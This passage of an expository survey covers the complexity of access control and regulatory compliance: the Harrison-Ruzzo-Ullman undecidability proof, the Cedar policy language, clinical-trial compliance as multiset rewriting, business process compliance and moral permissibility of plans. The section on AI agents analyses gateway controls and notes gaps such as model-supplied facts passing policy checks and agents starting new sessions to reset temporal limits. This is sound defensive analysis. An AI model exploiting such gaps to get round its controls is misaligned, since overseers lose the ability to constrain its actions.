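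To find out how restrictive Lithium is, Halpern and Weissman collected policies from libraries, including the Library of Congress, and examined parts of the US rules on medical privacy and Social Security. Everything they considered fit in Lithium once they had replaced defined terms with their definitions and separated permissions from prohibitions. They suspect that policy writers can usually make this separation, but they did not check this extensively. Threshold rules, such as excluding anyone whom two members blackball, need equality to show that the two members are different people. These rules fit if the database stores the number of objections instead of the objectors.

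### When actions change who holds which rights

So far the policies and facts have stayed fixed while the controller answers, but on a ward they change. For example, a nurse might give the robot access to the drug cabinet, and the robot might then start a helper program and pass the access on to it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether an algorithm can predict the results of such changes.

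Their model is a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file, a device or another subject), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, if a nurse manages the cabinet, a command can enter "open" in the cell for the robot and the cabinet.

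Checking whether the robot may currently open the cabinet takes one look-up. It is harder to decide whether any sequence of commands could enter a given right in a cell that did not contain it just before. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. They recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before checking for leaks, because a leak is not always bad. For example, an owner who shares a file also causes one.

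No algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. The proof shows that commands can imitate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape is a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the contents of its cell, so a cell with the symbol X has the right X. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right named after the machine's state, and the last subject has a right called "end".
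3. Each of the machine's possible moves becomes a command. Suppose that in state q, on reading X, the machine writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The command tests whether a subject s owns a subject s′ that has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives s the right p over itself.
4. If the machine moves right past the last cell, a command creates a new subject and links it to the end of the chain.
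5. At most one command applies at any time, so the system has to follow the machine step by step. The right named after the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does.

Harrison and colleagues also construct one particular system that imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine. No algorithm can decide the question for every starting table of this system.

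One of several restrictions that make the question decidable is to allow each command only one operation. No command can then both create a subject and give it rights, so the system cannot build the chain. The problem becomes NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, and takes polynomial time for any fixed system. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original proof that the problem is in NP. The proof assumed that deletions can never help produce a leak, but deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. Their corrected proof reaches the same conclusion. Harrison and colleagues considered single-operation systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

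If no command can create anything, the table has finitely many possible states, so the problem is decidable but still hard (PSPACE-complete). Harrison and Ruzzo later proved that if commands can create things but not delete or destroy them, the problem is undecidable when commands may test two rights at once and decidable when they may test only one.

Security can be much easier to decide for a system designed with that in mind. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* contrasts the 1976 theorem with a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, whose security an algorithm can decide in linear time. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because it only means they have to work on restricted or individual cases.

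Access control can remain decidable when it allows delegation. Dinesh and colleagues give a decidable logic in which a hospital can permit a patient to permit her mother to see her records. If the hospital says that the patient may say something on its behalf, and she says it, then the hospital says it too. The algorithm works from a given set of laws and does not have to consider every way people might later change them.

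### A language designed for analysis

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives up some expressive power in return for fast decisions and automatic analysis. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe its design. Each policy permits or forbids requests, and a request names who is acting, the action, the object and some context. The hospital's two rules could look like this:

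```
permit (principal == Robot::"r1",
        action == Action::"GiveDrug", resource)
when { resource.inDanger };

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"GiveDrug", resource)
unless { resource.consented || resource.inDanger };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" applies and no "forbid" does. It uses this fixed convention instead of priorities, so the exception for danger has to be written into the consent rule, as in first-order logic. Cedar cannot express the duty to give the drug or the duty to report.

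Cedar has no general loops, stored state or side effects, and it multiplies numbers only by constants. It evaluates conditions on the data it receives, without inferring missing facts, so it never has to reason by cases. Most operations take constant time and the rest take linear time. An index selects the policies relevant to the person and object in the request, so the engine can skip rules about other wards.

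Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, compared its speed with that of two other policy languages, using random inputs for three example applications. Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that developers typically see decisions in less than a millisecond.

Missing data can still lead Cedar to permit something a policy was meant to forbid. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that produces an error. If a patient's record has no consent field, the "forbid" above produces an error and is ignored, and a broad permission for the ward could then allow the drug. Cedar's validator is meant to prevent this. It checks policies against a description of the data and requires a policy to confirm that an optional field is present before reading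 it. This protection depends on someone running the validator and on the records matching the description.

Cedar can also analyze whole policies, for example to check whether two versions allow exactly the same requests. It translates the policies into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to numbers, text and other kinds of data. The main obstacle was group membership. Groups can contain other groups but must not form a circle, and stating this for all groups requires quantifiers, which would make the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy refers to only finitely many people and groups, so the formula only needs to state the condition for those.

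The translation is decidable, sound and complete, so it produces no false assurances or false alarms. On the example policies, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. In the worst case, deciding whether a policy ever applies is still at least as hard as SAT, because conditions can contain "and", "or" and "not".

Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", that Cedar denies requests by default, that the index never skips a relevant policy, and that the validator works as intended. They proved the translation correct on paper and were still working on the Lean proof in 2024. All these proofs concern a model of Cedar. The engine that makes the decisions is a separate Rust program, which the developers compare with the model on random inputs. This testing has found nearly two dozen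 bugs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) presents a narrower language whose rules become machine-checked C code, but concedes that both approaches move the need for trust elsewhere without removing it.

None of this contradicts the 1976 theorem. Cedar policies cannot change the data they read, but applications can. In Cutler and colleagues' example of a to-do list program, Andrew shares a list with a team of interns. The program updates its data, and Aaron, an intern, can then read the list. Cedar's analysis covers all data that fit the description, so it can prove that no member of the interns' team can create a list. Whether Aaron could ever gain access to another list depends on the program's commands, and no algorithm can decide such questions for all programs.

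### Limiting what AI agents do with tools

In March 2026, AWS began offering Cedar-based controls for AI agents to all its customers (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool request against the policies, then passes it on or blocks it.

AWS promises that the gateway, which runs outside the agent's code, intercepts and evaluates every action that goes through it. Malicious instructions hidden in a web page can therefore change the model's requests but not how the gateway evaluates them. The guarantee does not cover tools the agent can reach without going through the gateway.

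It also depends on where the facts come from. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a shop whose policy allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a signed login token, so the model cannot invent it, but the model supplies the order size. This is harmless if the tool then processes an order of exactly that size. It would be unsafe to let a hospital robot supply "life is in danger" in the same way, because the policy would check only that the model had made the claim.

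The gateway's operators can describe policies in ordinary language for a model to translate into Cedar. The analysis then checks for likely mistakes, such as a policy that never applies because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also show the effect of an edit. In one of AWS's examples, adding a condition to an exception allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old policy blocked, even though the edit looks like it makes the policy stricter.

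A mistranslated policy can pass such checks if it makes sense on its own. *AutoCedar* (2026) therefore expresses many of the requirements as Cedar policies, which it derives from reviewed documents before the model writes anything. The analysis can then prove that the model's policy stays within the requirements, or produce a request that shows it does not, but people still have to make sure the requirements are correct.

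Cedar considers one request at a time. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) calls such checks "necessary but often insufficient" for agents, because an agent could approve and deny the same insurance claim within seconds without any single step breaking a rule. AWS's new language, Dogwood, adds conditions on earlier events. The hospital could use Dogwood to stop the robot from docking until it had reported an injection given without consent. However, the robot could still avoid reporting the injection, without breaking a rule, by never docking. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) says the planned additions include rules about what must eventually happen.

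Cedar's automatic analysis does not support these temporal conditions, and a decision can take longer as the history grows. AWS's *Temporal policies* limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, each policy to three temporal operators, and the history to 24 hours, so a rule about doses over two days would exceed the history limit.

A policy can also fail because of timing. InfoQ gives the example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. If the policy adds up completed transfers, three simultaneous requests for $2,000 each all succeed, because none has finished when the gateway checks the others. A policy that adds up requests instead blocks the third.

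AWS's temporal policies use only the history of a single session. The caller chooses the session's identifier, and AWS warns in its documentation that a new session starts a new count. An agent that could choose its own identifiers could therefore get around a limit on doses by starting a new session, although AWS's blog post claims that an agent cannot bypass the policies whatever it does.

*LEANGUARD* (2026), another policy language for agents, comes with a Lean proof that its evaluator is correct for every formula and every history of events. Such a proof does not show that the history itself is trustworthy. InfoQ lists what Dogwood needs for a trustworthy history, including reliable timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers.

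## Regulated activities as rewriting systems and business processes

Temporal policies such as Dogwood's compare an agent's next request with what has already happened. Whether the agent can still reach its goal without missing a deadline is a plan question, and people who run drug trials face such questions. If a patient in a US trial has a serious and unexpected reaction, the trial's sponsor must send a written report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of learning about it. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must also phone or fax the FDA within 7 days.

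In *A Rewriting Framework for Activities Subject to Regulations*, Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2012) model regulated activities in a form that a computer can search. They had in mind a software assistant that would plan patients' visits and raise an alarm when staff departed from the rules.

### States as collections of facts

Their method is multiset rewriting. A multiset is a collection that may contain several copies of the same thing. A state of the trial is a multiset of facts, each with a timestamp:

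```
Time@5, Dose(Ann)@5, Status(Ann, normal)@5, Blood(Ann, scheduled)@7
```

In this example, the facts are that it is day 5, Ann has had a dose today, her status is normal, and she has a blood test scheduled for day 7. An action replaces some facts with others. On day 7, the blood test replaces Blood(Ann, scheduled)@7 with either Blood(Ann, positive)@7 or Blood(Ann, negative)@7. Kanovich and colleagues call an action with several possible outcomes a branching action.

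Only the clock advances time, by replacing Time@T with Time@(T + 1). All other actions are instantaneous, and the facts they create are dated today or a fixed number of days ahead. An action can also have time conditions, which each compare two timestamps, such as "today is more than 7 days after the reaction".

The model represents regulations as critical states, which a plan must avoid. For the 7-day rule, a state is critical if it contains a detected problem, a note that nobody has told the FDA about it, and a current time more than 7 days after the detection. For the 15-day rule, the paper's pattern consists of a detected problem and a report dated more than 15 days later. If the report fact appears only when the sponsor files the report, this pattern catches late reports but not missing ones. To catch missing reports, a pattern has to include an explicit fact that the report is missing,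 as the 7-day pattern does.

### The plan compliance problem

Goals are also patterns. In one example, the goal is to collect a patient's data 25 times at intervals of 28 days, give or take 5 days. A plan needs branches because a positive blood test may call for different next steps from a negative one. A plan is compliant if it never passes through a critical state and every branch ends in a goal state. The plan compliance problem is to decide whether a compliant plan exists for given actions, goals, critical states and an initial state.

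A plan ends when it reaches its goal, so later deadlines do not affect it. Suppose Ann has a life-threatening reaction three days before her last data are due. A plan that collects the data and never notifies the FDA is compliant, because it ends before the 7-day notification deadline. To prevent this, the goal must also require that no notification is outstanding.

A compliant plan also gives no protection against people who depart from it. *Collaborative Planning With Confidentiality* (Kanovich, Rowe and Scedrov, 2011) therefore defines a stronger property, system compliance, which requires that no sequence of available actions leads to a critical state. In the paper's example, a patient does not want the lab technician to learn both her name and her test result, so the receptionist replaces her name with a number and the sample goes to the lab under that number. This plan is compliant.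 But if the technician can read the patient's original request, which includes her name, the system is not compliant, even though the plan never has the technician read it. Plan compliance is enough for a controller that decides every action itself. If other people or programs act on the same ward, the hospital may need system compliance.

### Why the general problem is undecidable

Kanovich, Rowe and Scedrov proved in 2009 that no algorithm solves the plan compliance problem for arbitrary actions. One way to see why is to let a plan imitate a program with two counters, since such programs can compute anything that a Turing machine can:

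1. The number of copies of a fact A is the value of one counter, and the number of copies of a fact B is the value of the other. A further fact records the current line of the program.
2. To add one to a counter, an action creates a copy of its fact. To subtract one, an action removes a copy.
3. The program must also be able to test whether a counter is zero. An action can require that a copy of A is present, but it cannot require that there are none. The action for "the counter is zero" therefore creates a marker, which the next action removes, and any state that contains both this marker and a copy of A is critical.
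4. A compliant plan can take the "zero" action only when the counter really is zero. It can reach the program's last line exactly when the program halts, which is undecidable.

This construction needs the critical states because they provide its only test for zero. Kanovich and colleagues note that system compliance remains decidable for arbitrary actions in the model without time. Deciding it only requires checking whether the actions can ever produce a forbidden pattern, and extra facts never prevent an action.

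### Balanced actions

Like the undecidability proof for the access matrix, the construction also needs states that can grow without limit. An action is balanced if it creates as many facts as it removes. If all actions are balanced, every state has the same number of facts as the initial one, so the counters cannot grow beyond a fixed size.

Few real activities are balanced when described naturally, since filing a report adds a report. But the initial state can include a supply of blank forms, so that filing a report turns a blank form into a completed one. Balanced actions can then imitate any plan that keeps the number of facts needed at once within a fixed limit. The designer can choose any limit but must choose it in advance. A robot that runs out of blank forms cannot report anything, and Kanovich, Rowe and Scedrov mention that agents might fight over the shared space.

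### Making time finite

Even with balanced actions, the clock can run forever, so there are still infinitely many states. Kanovich and colleagues solve this by recording the gaps between timestamps instead of the timestamps. This works because all time conditions compare two timestamps, so shifting every timestamp by the same number of days doesn't affect whether the conditions hold.

Very long gaps do not need exact values either. Let Dmax be the largest number in the rules, the goals and the initial state. If Dmax is 15, no rule can distinguish a gap of 16 days from a gap of 200, so the model records both as ∞. With Dmax = 3, for example, these two states count as the same:

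```
Dose@3, Sample@4, Time@11, Visit@12, Report@14
Dose@0, Sample@1, Time@6,  Visit@7,  Report@9
```

Both become ⟨Dose, 1, Sample, ∞, Time, 1, Visit, 2, Report⟩.

The model can wrongly treat two states as the same only if a fact lies more than Dmax days ahead. For example, if Dmax is 3, a visit in four days and a visit in five days both have a gap of ∞. A day later, one visit is three days away and the other is four, so the rules can distinguish the two states. Actions cannot create such distant facts, because they can only schedule facts a fixed number of days ahead, and Dmax is at least that number.

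The number of different states is then at most

(Dmax + 2)ᵐ⁻¹ · Jᵐ · (D + 2mk)ᵐᵏ,

where m is the number of facts in a state, k the largest number of symbols in a fact, J the number of predicates (such as "Detected") and D the number of names and function symbols. The three factors have simple explanations:

- Each of the m − 1 gaps is a number from 0 to Dmax or ∞.
- Each of the m facts uses one of J predicates.
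- There are at most mk places for names. Each holds either one of the D original symbols or one of 2mk names for things that the actions create, such as case numbers. That many are enough because the model can reuse a name once it has disappeared from the state.

For example, when the 7-day rule applies to a single patient, Ann, who has just had a life-threatening reaction, the state consists of the time, Detected(Ann), and either Unreported(Ann) or Reported(Ann). Then m = 3, k = 2, J = 4, D = 1 and Dmax = 7, so the bound is 9² · 4³ · 13⁶ = 25,022,177,856.

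A compliant plan can pass through only 80 states. Before the report there are eight, because the reaction is between zero and seven days old. After the report there are 72, with eight possible gaps between the reaction and the report and nine between the report and today. The bound is a huge overestimate, but this does not affect the complexity result, which depends only on how many digits the bound has.

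### Memory and time for balanced plans

Without branching actions, an algorithm can guess a plan one action at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter. Once the counter exceeds the bound, the plan must have repeated a state, so a shorter plan without the loop would also work. For Ann's case the counter needs 35 binary digits. With 30 facts and otherwise the same numbers, the bound has about 170 decimal digits, but the counter still needs fewer than 600 binary digits. The algorithm therefore uses polynomial memory. A deterministic algorithm can solve the same problem with at most polynomially more memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

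It is also PSPACE-hard. Kanovich, Rowe and Scedrov encode a Turing machine much as the access-matrix proof does, but with a tape of fixed length. Each instruction is balanced because it replaces two facts, one for the symbol in the current cell and one for the machine's position and state, with two others. The encoding has a single agent and no critical states. The difficulty therefore comes from planning, which is just as hard in the worst case for a robot with no rules to obey.

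Branching actions make the problem EXPTIME-complete. A plan must work for every outcome, and ten tests with three outcomes each give 59,049 branches. An algorithm can avoid listing them by working backwards. It marks all non-critical goal states, then repeatedly marks every other non-critical state in which some action leads only to marked states, until nothing changes. A compliant plan exists if the initial state ends up marked. With exponentially many states, this takes exponential time. The hardness proof encodes alternating Turing machines, in which some steps are free choices and others must succeed for every outcome.

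The journal version, *A rewriting framework and logic for activities subject to regulations* (Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues, 2015), also shows that the problem would be undecidable without the restrictions on actions and time conditions. A designer who drops one of them to make the model more realistic may lose the guarantee that a search will end.

### Experiments with one patient's visit

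The 2012 paper includes tests in Maude, a language and tool based on rewriting. A patient has vital signs, blood and urine tests on the same day. The urine result is normal, high or very high. After a very high result, the patient must repeat the urine test within five days, and if the second result is still high or very high, a kidney test follows on the same day.

Kanovich and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the search. Treating plans as the same if they differ only in the order their branches are listed reduced the number of states by a factor of 8 on average. Merging the three initial tests, whose order makes no difference, into a single step reduced the number of states by a factor of 23. Together, the two changes reduced the number of states by a factor of 58 and the search time by a factor of 118.

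| Largest number in the rules (Dmax) | Basic version | With both improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,000 states, 91 seconds | 1,000 states, 1 second |
| 2 | 166,000 states, 263 seconds | 3,000 states, 2 seconds |
| 4 | 373,000 states, 603 seconds | 6,000 states, 5 seconds |
| 6 | 755,000 states, 1,651 seconds | 13,000 states, 13 seconds |
| 8 | unfinished after 40 minutes | 23,000 states, 26 seconds |

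These gains were measured against the group's own basic version in a tiny scenario. The goal of 25 visits at intervals of 23 to 33 days would need a Dmax of at least 33 and many more facts. Merging is also safe only for actions that do not affect one another, so it helps less where the order of events matters, as it does with most duties to report.

In the Maude version, an action can take place only if none of its outcomes is critical. The same rule applies to the clock, so if a notification is due today, the clock stops until the plan includes it. This is convenient for searching for plans, but a real clock does not stop, so staff still have to carry out each step on its day. Maude can also use the same definition of a critical state to monitor an actual trial, which only requires testing the current state.

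### Time without fixed steps

Measuring time in days is precise enough for reports to the FDA, but not for a drug pump. *Compliance in Real Time Multiset Rewriting Models* (Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues, 2018) allows any non-negative real number as a timestamp and lets the clock advance by any amount.

A plan could then miss a violation by advancing the clock past it. For example, if a state is critical at exactly time 3.5, a plan that advances the clock from 1.5 to 4.5 in one step never contains that state, although a real process would pass through it. Kanovich and colleagues therefore count a plan as compliant only if it stays free of critical states however one divides its clock steps into smaller ones.

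There are infinitely many ways to do so, but again only finitely many differences matter. The model records the truncated gaps between the whole-number parts of the timestamps and the order of their fractional parts, which it arranges around a circle. Each step of the clock moves the current time just far enough around the circle to reach the next position, so it cannot skip a critical state. For balanced actions without branching, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is with whole days, but without balance it is undecidable.

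### Rewriting a request into an answer

Rewriting can also answer single permission queries. In term rewriting, rules transform an expression step by step until no rule applies. In *Access control and obligations in the category-based metamodel*, Alves, Degtyarev and Fernández use it to evaluate access policies. The rules turn a request such as "may this doctor read this record?" into a question about the doctor's categories, then into a search through those categories' permissions, and finally into "grant" or "deny".

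Such a controller needs two properties, termination and confluence. Termination means that every sequence of rewriting steps ends, so each request gets an answer. It fails if ward A's rule refers the request to ward B and ward B's rule refers it back. Confluence means that different sequences of steps from the same expression can always be continued to a common result, so the answer does not depend on the order in which the program applies the rules. Confluence fails if the hospital's consent rule is "without consent, rewrite the request to *deny*" and its danger rule is "if life is in danger, rewrite it to *grant*". Both rules apply to the unconscious patient, so the answer depends on which one the program tries first.

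Together, the two properties guarantee exactly one final answer to every request. No algorithm can decide termination for all sets of rewrite rules, so a designer has to prove it for each particular set. Once a finite set is known to terminate, an algorithm can test confluence by examining the finitely many ways two rules can overlap. Neither property would be desirable for the clinical trial. The clock should be able to run forever, and different actions should lead to different states, or there would be nothing to plan.

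Alves and colleagues also cover obligations that begin with one event and end with another. For example, when a fire alarm goes off, the security team must call the fire department before anyone turns off the alarm. The obligation is collective, so one call from any member of the team fulfils it. At any moment an obligation is pending, fulfilled, violated or invalid. It is invalid if the event that ends it had already happened when the obligation arose.

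### Procedures that somebody has already written

Many robots do not plan from scratch but follow procedures written in advance. Research on business processes studies whether such procedures comply with obligations that have a trigger and a deadline. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, consider structured processes, which combine tasks in three ways:

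- In a sequence, tasks follow one another.
- In a parallel block, all branches take place, and their tasks may interleave in any order.
- In a choice, exactly one branch takes place.

These blocks can contain one another, but there are no loops. For example, a robot takes a blood sample and fetches a drug in either order, then gives the drug or returns it, and then docks. This process has four possible runs. Of the 604 processes in a well-known collection from the software company SAP, 406 are structured, and an algorithm can convert another 78 to structured form.

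Each task makes certain literals true or false, and they stay that way until another task changes them. An achievement obligation requires something to be true at least once between the trigger and the deadline, such as a report being made between the injection and docking. A maintenance obligation requires something to stay true throughout, such as the drug compartment being locked from the pharmacy to the bedside. Because literals persist, a report from an earlier injection can count as the report for a later one. To prevent this, the process needs a task that resets "reported", or separate literals for the two injections.

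Checking one run is easy. The algorithm goes through the run once and keeps a list of the obligations in force. For 100 tasks and 50 obligations, this takes roughly 5,000 formula evaluations. The difficulty comes from the number of runs, since a single parallel block of ten tasks has 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Does some run comply?

A process is partially compliant if at least one of its runs fulfils all the obligations. Deciding this is NP-complete. It is in NP because a compliant run is a short proof of partial compliance.

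A robot's delivery round illustrates the hardness proof. The robot has to visit every ward once, in any order, so the visits form a parallel block. Infection control forbids some direct moves, such as going from the burns ward straight to the isolation ward. A compliant run is a route through all the wards that uses only permitted moves. Finding such a route is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues turn any such problem into a process with one task for each stop and one obligation for each forbidden move. They add a final dummy task so that the last stop also has a successor.

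Infection-control rules of this form are plausible in a real hospital, unlike the artificial rule sets in many hardness proofs. With ten wards, though, a standard method needs only about 100,000 steps, because it builds routes through larger sets of wards from routes through smaller ones.

### Does every run comply?

A process is fully compliant if all its runs fulfil the obligations. Deciding whether a process is fully compliant is coNP-complete, and a single violating run proves that it is not. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2022), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, show that the problem is this hard even with only one obligation that has no trigger or deadline.

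They start from a propositional formula φ and ask whether it is a tautology. The process first makes every variable in φ true. It then goes through one choice for each variable, which either keeps the variable true or makes it false. The only obligation is to keep φ true throughout. Every combination of values occurs at the end of some run, so all runs comply exactly when φ is a tautology. With thirty choices, the process has only 61 tasks but more than a billion runs.

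The difficulty here comes from the formula. The table shows what happens if the triggers, deadlines and requirements can only be single literals.

| Obligations | Does every run comply? | Does some run comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, literals only | P | P |
| Several, always in force, literals only | P | NP-complete |
| One, with trigger and deadline, literals only | P | unknown in December 2022 |
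| Several, with triggers and deadlines, literals only | P | NP-complete |
| Any of these, with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

With literals only, checking whether every run complies can be easier than finding one compliant run. Breaking a single obligation is enough for a violation, so an algorithm can look for violations of each obligation separately. A compliant run has to fulfil all the obligations at once, and a choice that helps with one may break another. In the delivery round, it is easy to tell whether *every* order of visits is permitted, because one forbidden move makes the answer no.

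*Proving Regulatory Compliance*, a doctoral thesis (Colombo Tosatto, 2015), shows that the general problems remain NP-complete and coNP-complete when the rules specify how to compensate for a violation, as contrary-to-duty rules do.

### The polynomial algorithm

Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, give an algorithm for checking every run when the obligations contain only literals. For the duty to report an injection before docking, it works roughly as follows:

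1. Describe a violation: an injection, then docking, with no report in between and none already on record.
2. Draw the process as a tree. The tasks are its leaves, and the sequences, parallel blocks and choices are the nodes above them.
3. Pick a task that triggers the duty, and remove the alternatives that would exclude this task.
4. Move up from that task to the root. At each node, work out how much the neighbouring blocks can contribute to a violation. At a choice, take the branch that helps the violation most. In a parallel block, assume the worst order.
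5. If the parts of a violation come together at any node, the process is not fully compliant. Otherwise, repeat the procedure for the next task that triggers the duty.

With literals, the algorithm sorts what each block can contribute to a violation into a small, fixed number of classes and discards any class that is strictly worse than another, so it never has to list the runs. With formulas, it might have to store which combinations of facts each block can produce, and there can be exponentially many.

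The hospital's report rule does not quite fit this version, because its trigger has two parts: the robot gave the drug, and the patient had not consented. But if the procedure has separate branches for patients with and without consent, the injection in the branch without consent can set the literal "given without consent", which is then the only literal the trigger needs. Similarly, if either a written or a spoken report will do, both tasks can set "reported". The person who labels the tasks then does some of the algorithm's work, and a wrong label leads to a wrong result.

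Some earlier methods were faster but only approximate. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues describe one that runs in polynomial time but treats parallel branches independently, so it ignores runs in which their tasks interleave. It could miss a case where a robot unlocks the drug compartment for one task while another task requires it to be locked.

### An agent with a fixed library of procedures

If an agent only follows procedures from a fixed library, engineers can do most of this computation before the agent starts work. They can check each procedure once, and again whenever the rules change. An exponential worst case matters less for a check that runs overnight in an office than for one that runs at a patient's bedside. If a procedure fails the check, the violating run shows where to repair it. While the agent is working, its controller only has to follow a single run, which is easy.

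Full compliance is the right standard if the agent cannot control which run takes place. Partial compliance is enough if the agent fully controls the run, since the engineers can then store one compliant run for it to follow. In most procedures on a ward, the robot has only partial control, because it chooses the order of its tasks while patients and staff determine how they turn out. The robot then needs a strategy that complies whatever other people do, as in a plan with branching actions.

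This makes the problem harder again if the obligations can contain formulas. When the robot's choices alternate with other people's, a single obligation can encode the same alternating "for every" and "there is" statements as nested obligations in KD, so the problem is PSPACE-hard. The problem is also in PSPACE, because without loops every run is short and an algorithm can explore the runs one at a time.

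Checking each procedure separately is also not enough if the agent can combine them. One procedure may leave the drug compartment open, and the next may assume it is closed. Two procedures that run at the same time form a parallel block, so the same algorithms can check the combination. A library of 50 procedures has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Checking all of these is feasible with the polynomial algorithm, but the number of combinations grows exponentially if any number of procedures can run together. The hospital could limit how many procedures the robot may run at once.

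Structured processes in this sense also exclude loops, so "Check the patient every hour until the doctor arrives" does not qualify, although engineers can write it out for a fixed number of hours. If no procedure in the library fits a patient, the agent has to either stop and ask for help or build a new plan from individual actions. If it builds a new plan, it has to solve the plan compliance problem, with its full worst-case complexity, while the patient waits.

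## Moral permissibility of plans

Whether a plan for a clinical trial is compliant depends only on the states the plan passes through, but applying many moral principles requires more information than the plan contains. For example, whether a robot has harmed a patient depends on what would have happened if it had done less, and whether it should have helped depends on what else it could have done. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) formalizes six moral principles for plans and determines how hard it is to judge a given plan by each. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a later version in 2020 (listed in *Felix Lindner Publications*).

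### A planning model with moral values

The model extends classical planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, and every action has a predictable result. The model consists of:

- state variables, each with a finite list of possible values (a fact gives one variable a value, such as "the lever is on the left");
- actions, each with a precondition and with effects that can depend on the current state;
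- outside events, which happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, provided their preconditions hold;
- a starting state and a goal;
- a moral value for every fact and every action of the agent, which can be any real number.

A negative value means that a fact or action is morally bad, and a harm is a fact with a negative value. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. An action's value can differ from the values of its effects, because deontological ethics can treat an act as wrong in itself.

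| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Judging a given plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions has a negative value | in P |
| Do-no-harm | every harm in its final state would remain whichever of its actions the agent skipped | coNP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no harm in its final state is a means to the goal | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | it satisfies deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has a positive value | coNP-complete |
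| Asimovian | no plan at all would avoid any of the harms in its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has a higher value than its final state | PSPACE-complete |

The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction.

### Two trolley problems

In the switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The model has one variable each for the lever, the trolley's position, the man and the group of five. The only action, pulling the lever, has value 0. At time 1 the trolley moves onto the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 it runs over whoever is there. The survival of the five has value 5 and their death −5, while the man's survival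 has value 1 and his death −1. The goal is for the five to survive.

In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. He is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and pushing him moves him from the first state to the second. The push itself has value −1. At time 1, the trolley kills the five people if the man is still on the bridge.

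In both versions, acting leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. The definitions give these verdicts:

| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man | Doing nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
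| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | impermissible |

The Asimovian principle forbids every option because it applies to each harm separately. One plan would save the one man and another would save the five, so whatever the bystander does, somebody dies whom another plan would have saved. A controller using this principle would have no permitted plan, like the hospital robot when the consent rule and the danger rule both stay in force.

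Deontology is the easiest principle to apply. The controller goes through the plan once and looks up the value of each action, so a plan with 20 actions takes 20 look-ups.

### Skipping parts of a plan

The do-no-harm principle compares a plan with every shortened version of itself, because comparing it only with doing nothing would miss some cases. Suppose a patient is in pain, and the robot gives a painkiller and later an antidote that cancels it. The patient ends up in pain, as if the robot had done nothing. Skipping only the antidote would have prevented this, so the principle forbids the plan.

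A no answer has a short proof, which names a harm in the final state and a set of actions that the robot could have skipped to avoid it. Anyone can check this by simulating the shortened plan, so the problem is in coNP. To show that it is also coNP-hard, Lindner and colleagues reduce from 3-SAT. Translated to the ward, their construction is a plan for a patient who is already in pain:

1. For each variable in the 3-SAT formula, one action gives the patient a particular medicine. Giving the medicine makes the variable true, and skipping it leaves the variable false.
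2. For each clause, one action runs a check. The check succeeds if at least one of the clause's three alternatives holds, as in "medicine 1 given, or medicine 4 given, or medicine 7 not given".
3. The next action gives the painkiller, which is the goal of the plan. The painkiller works only if every check has succeeded.
4. The last action gives the antidote, which brings back the pain.

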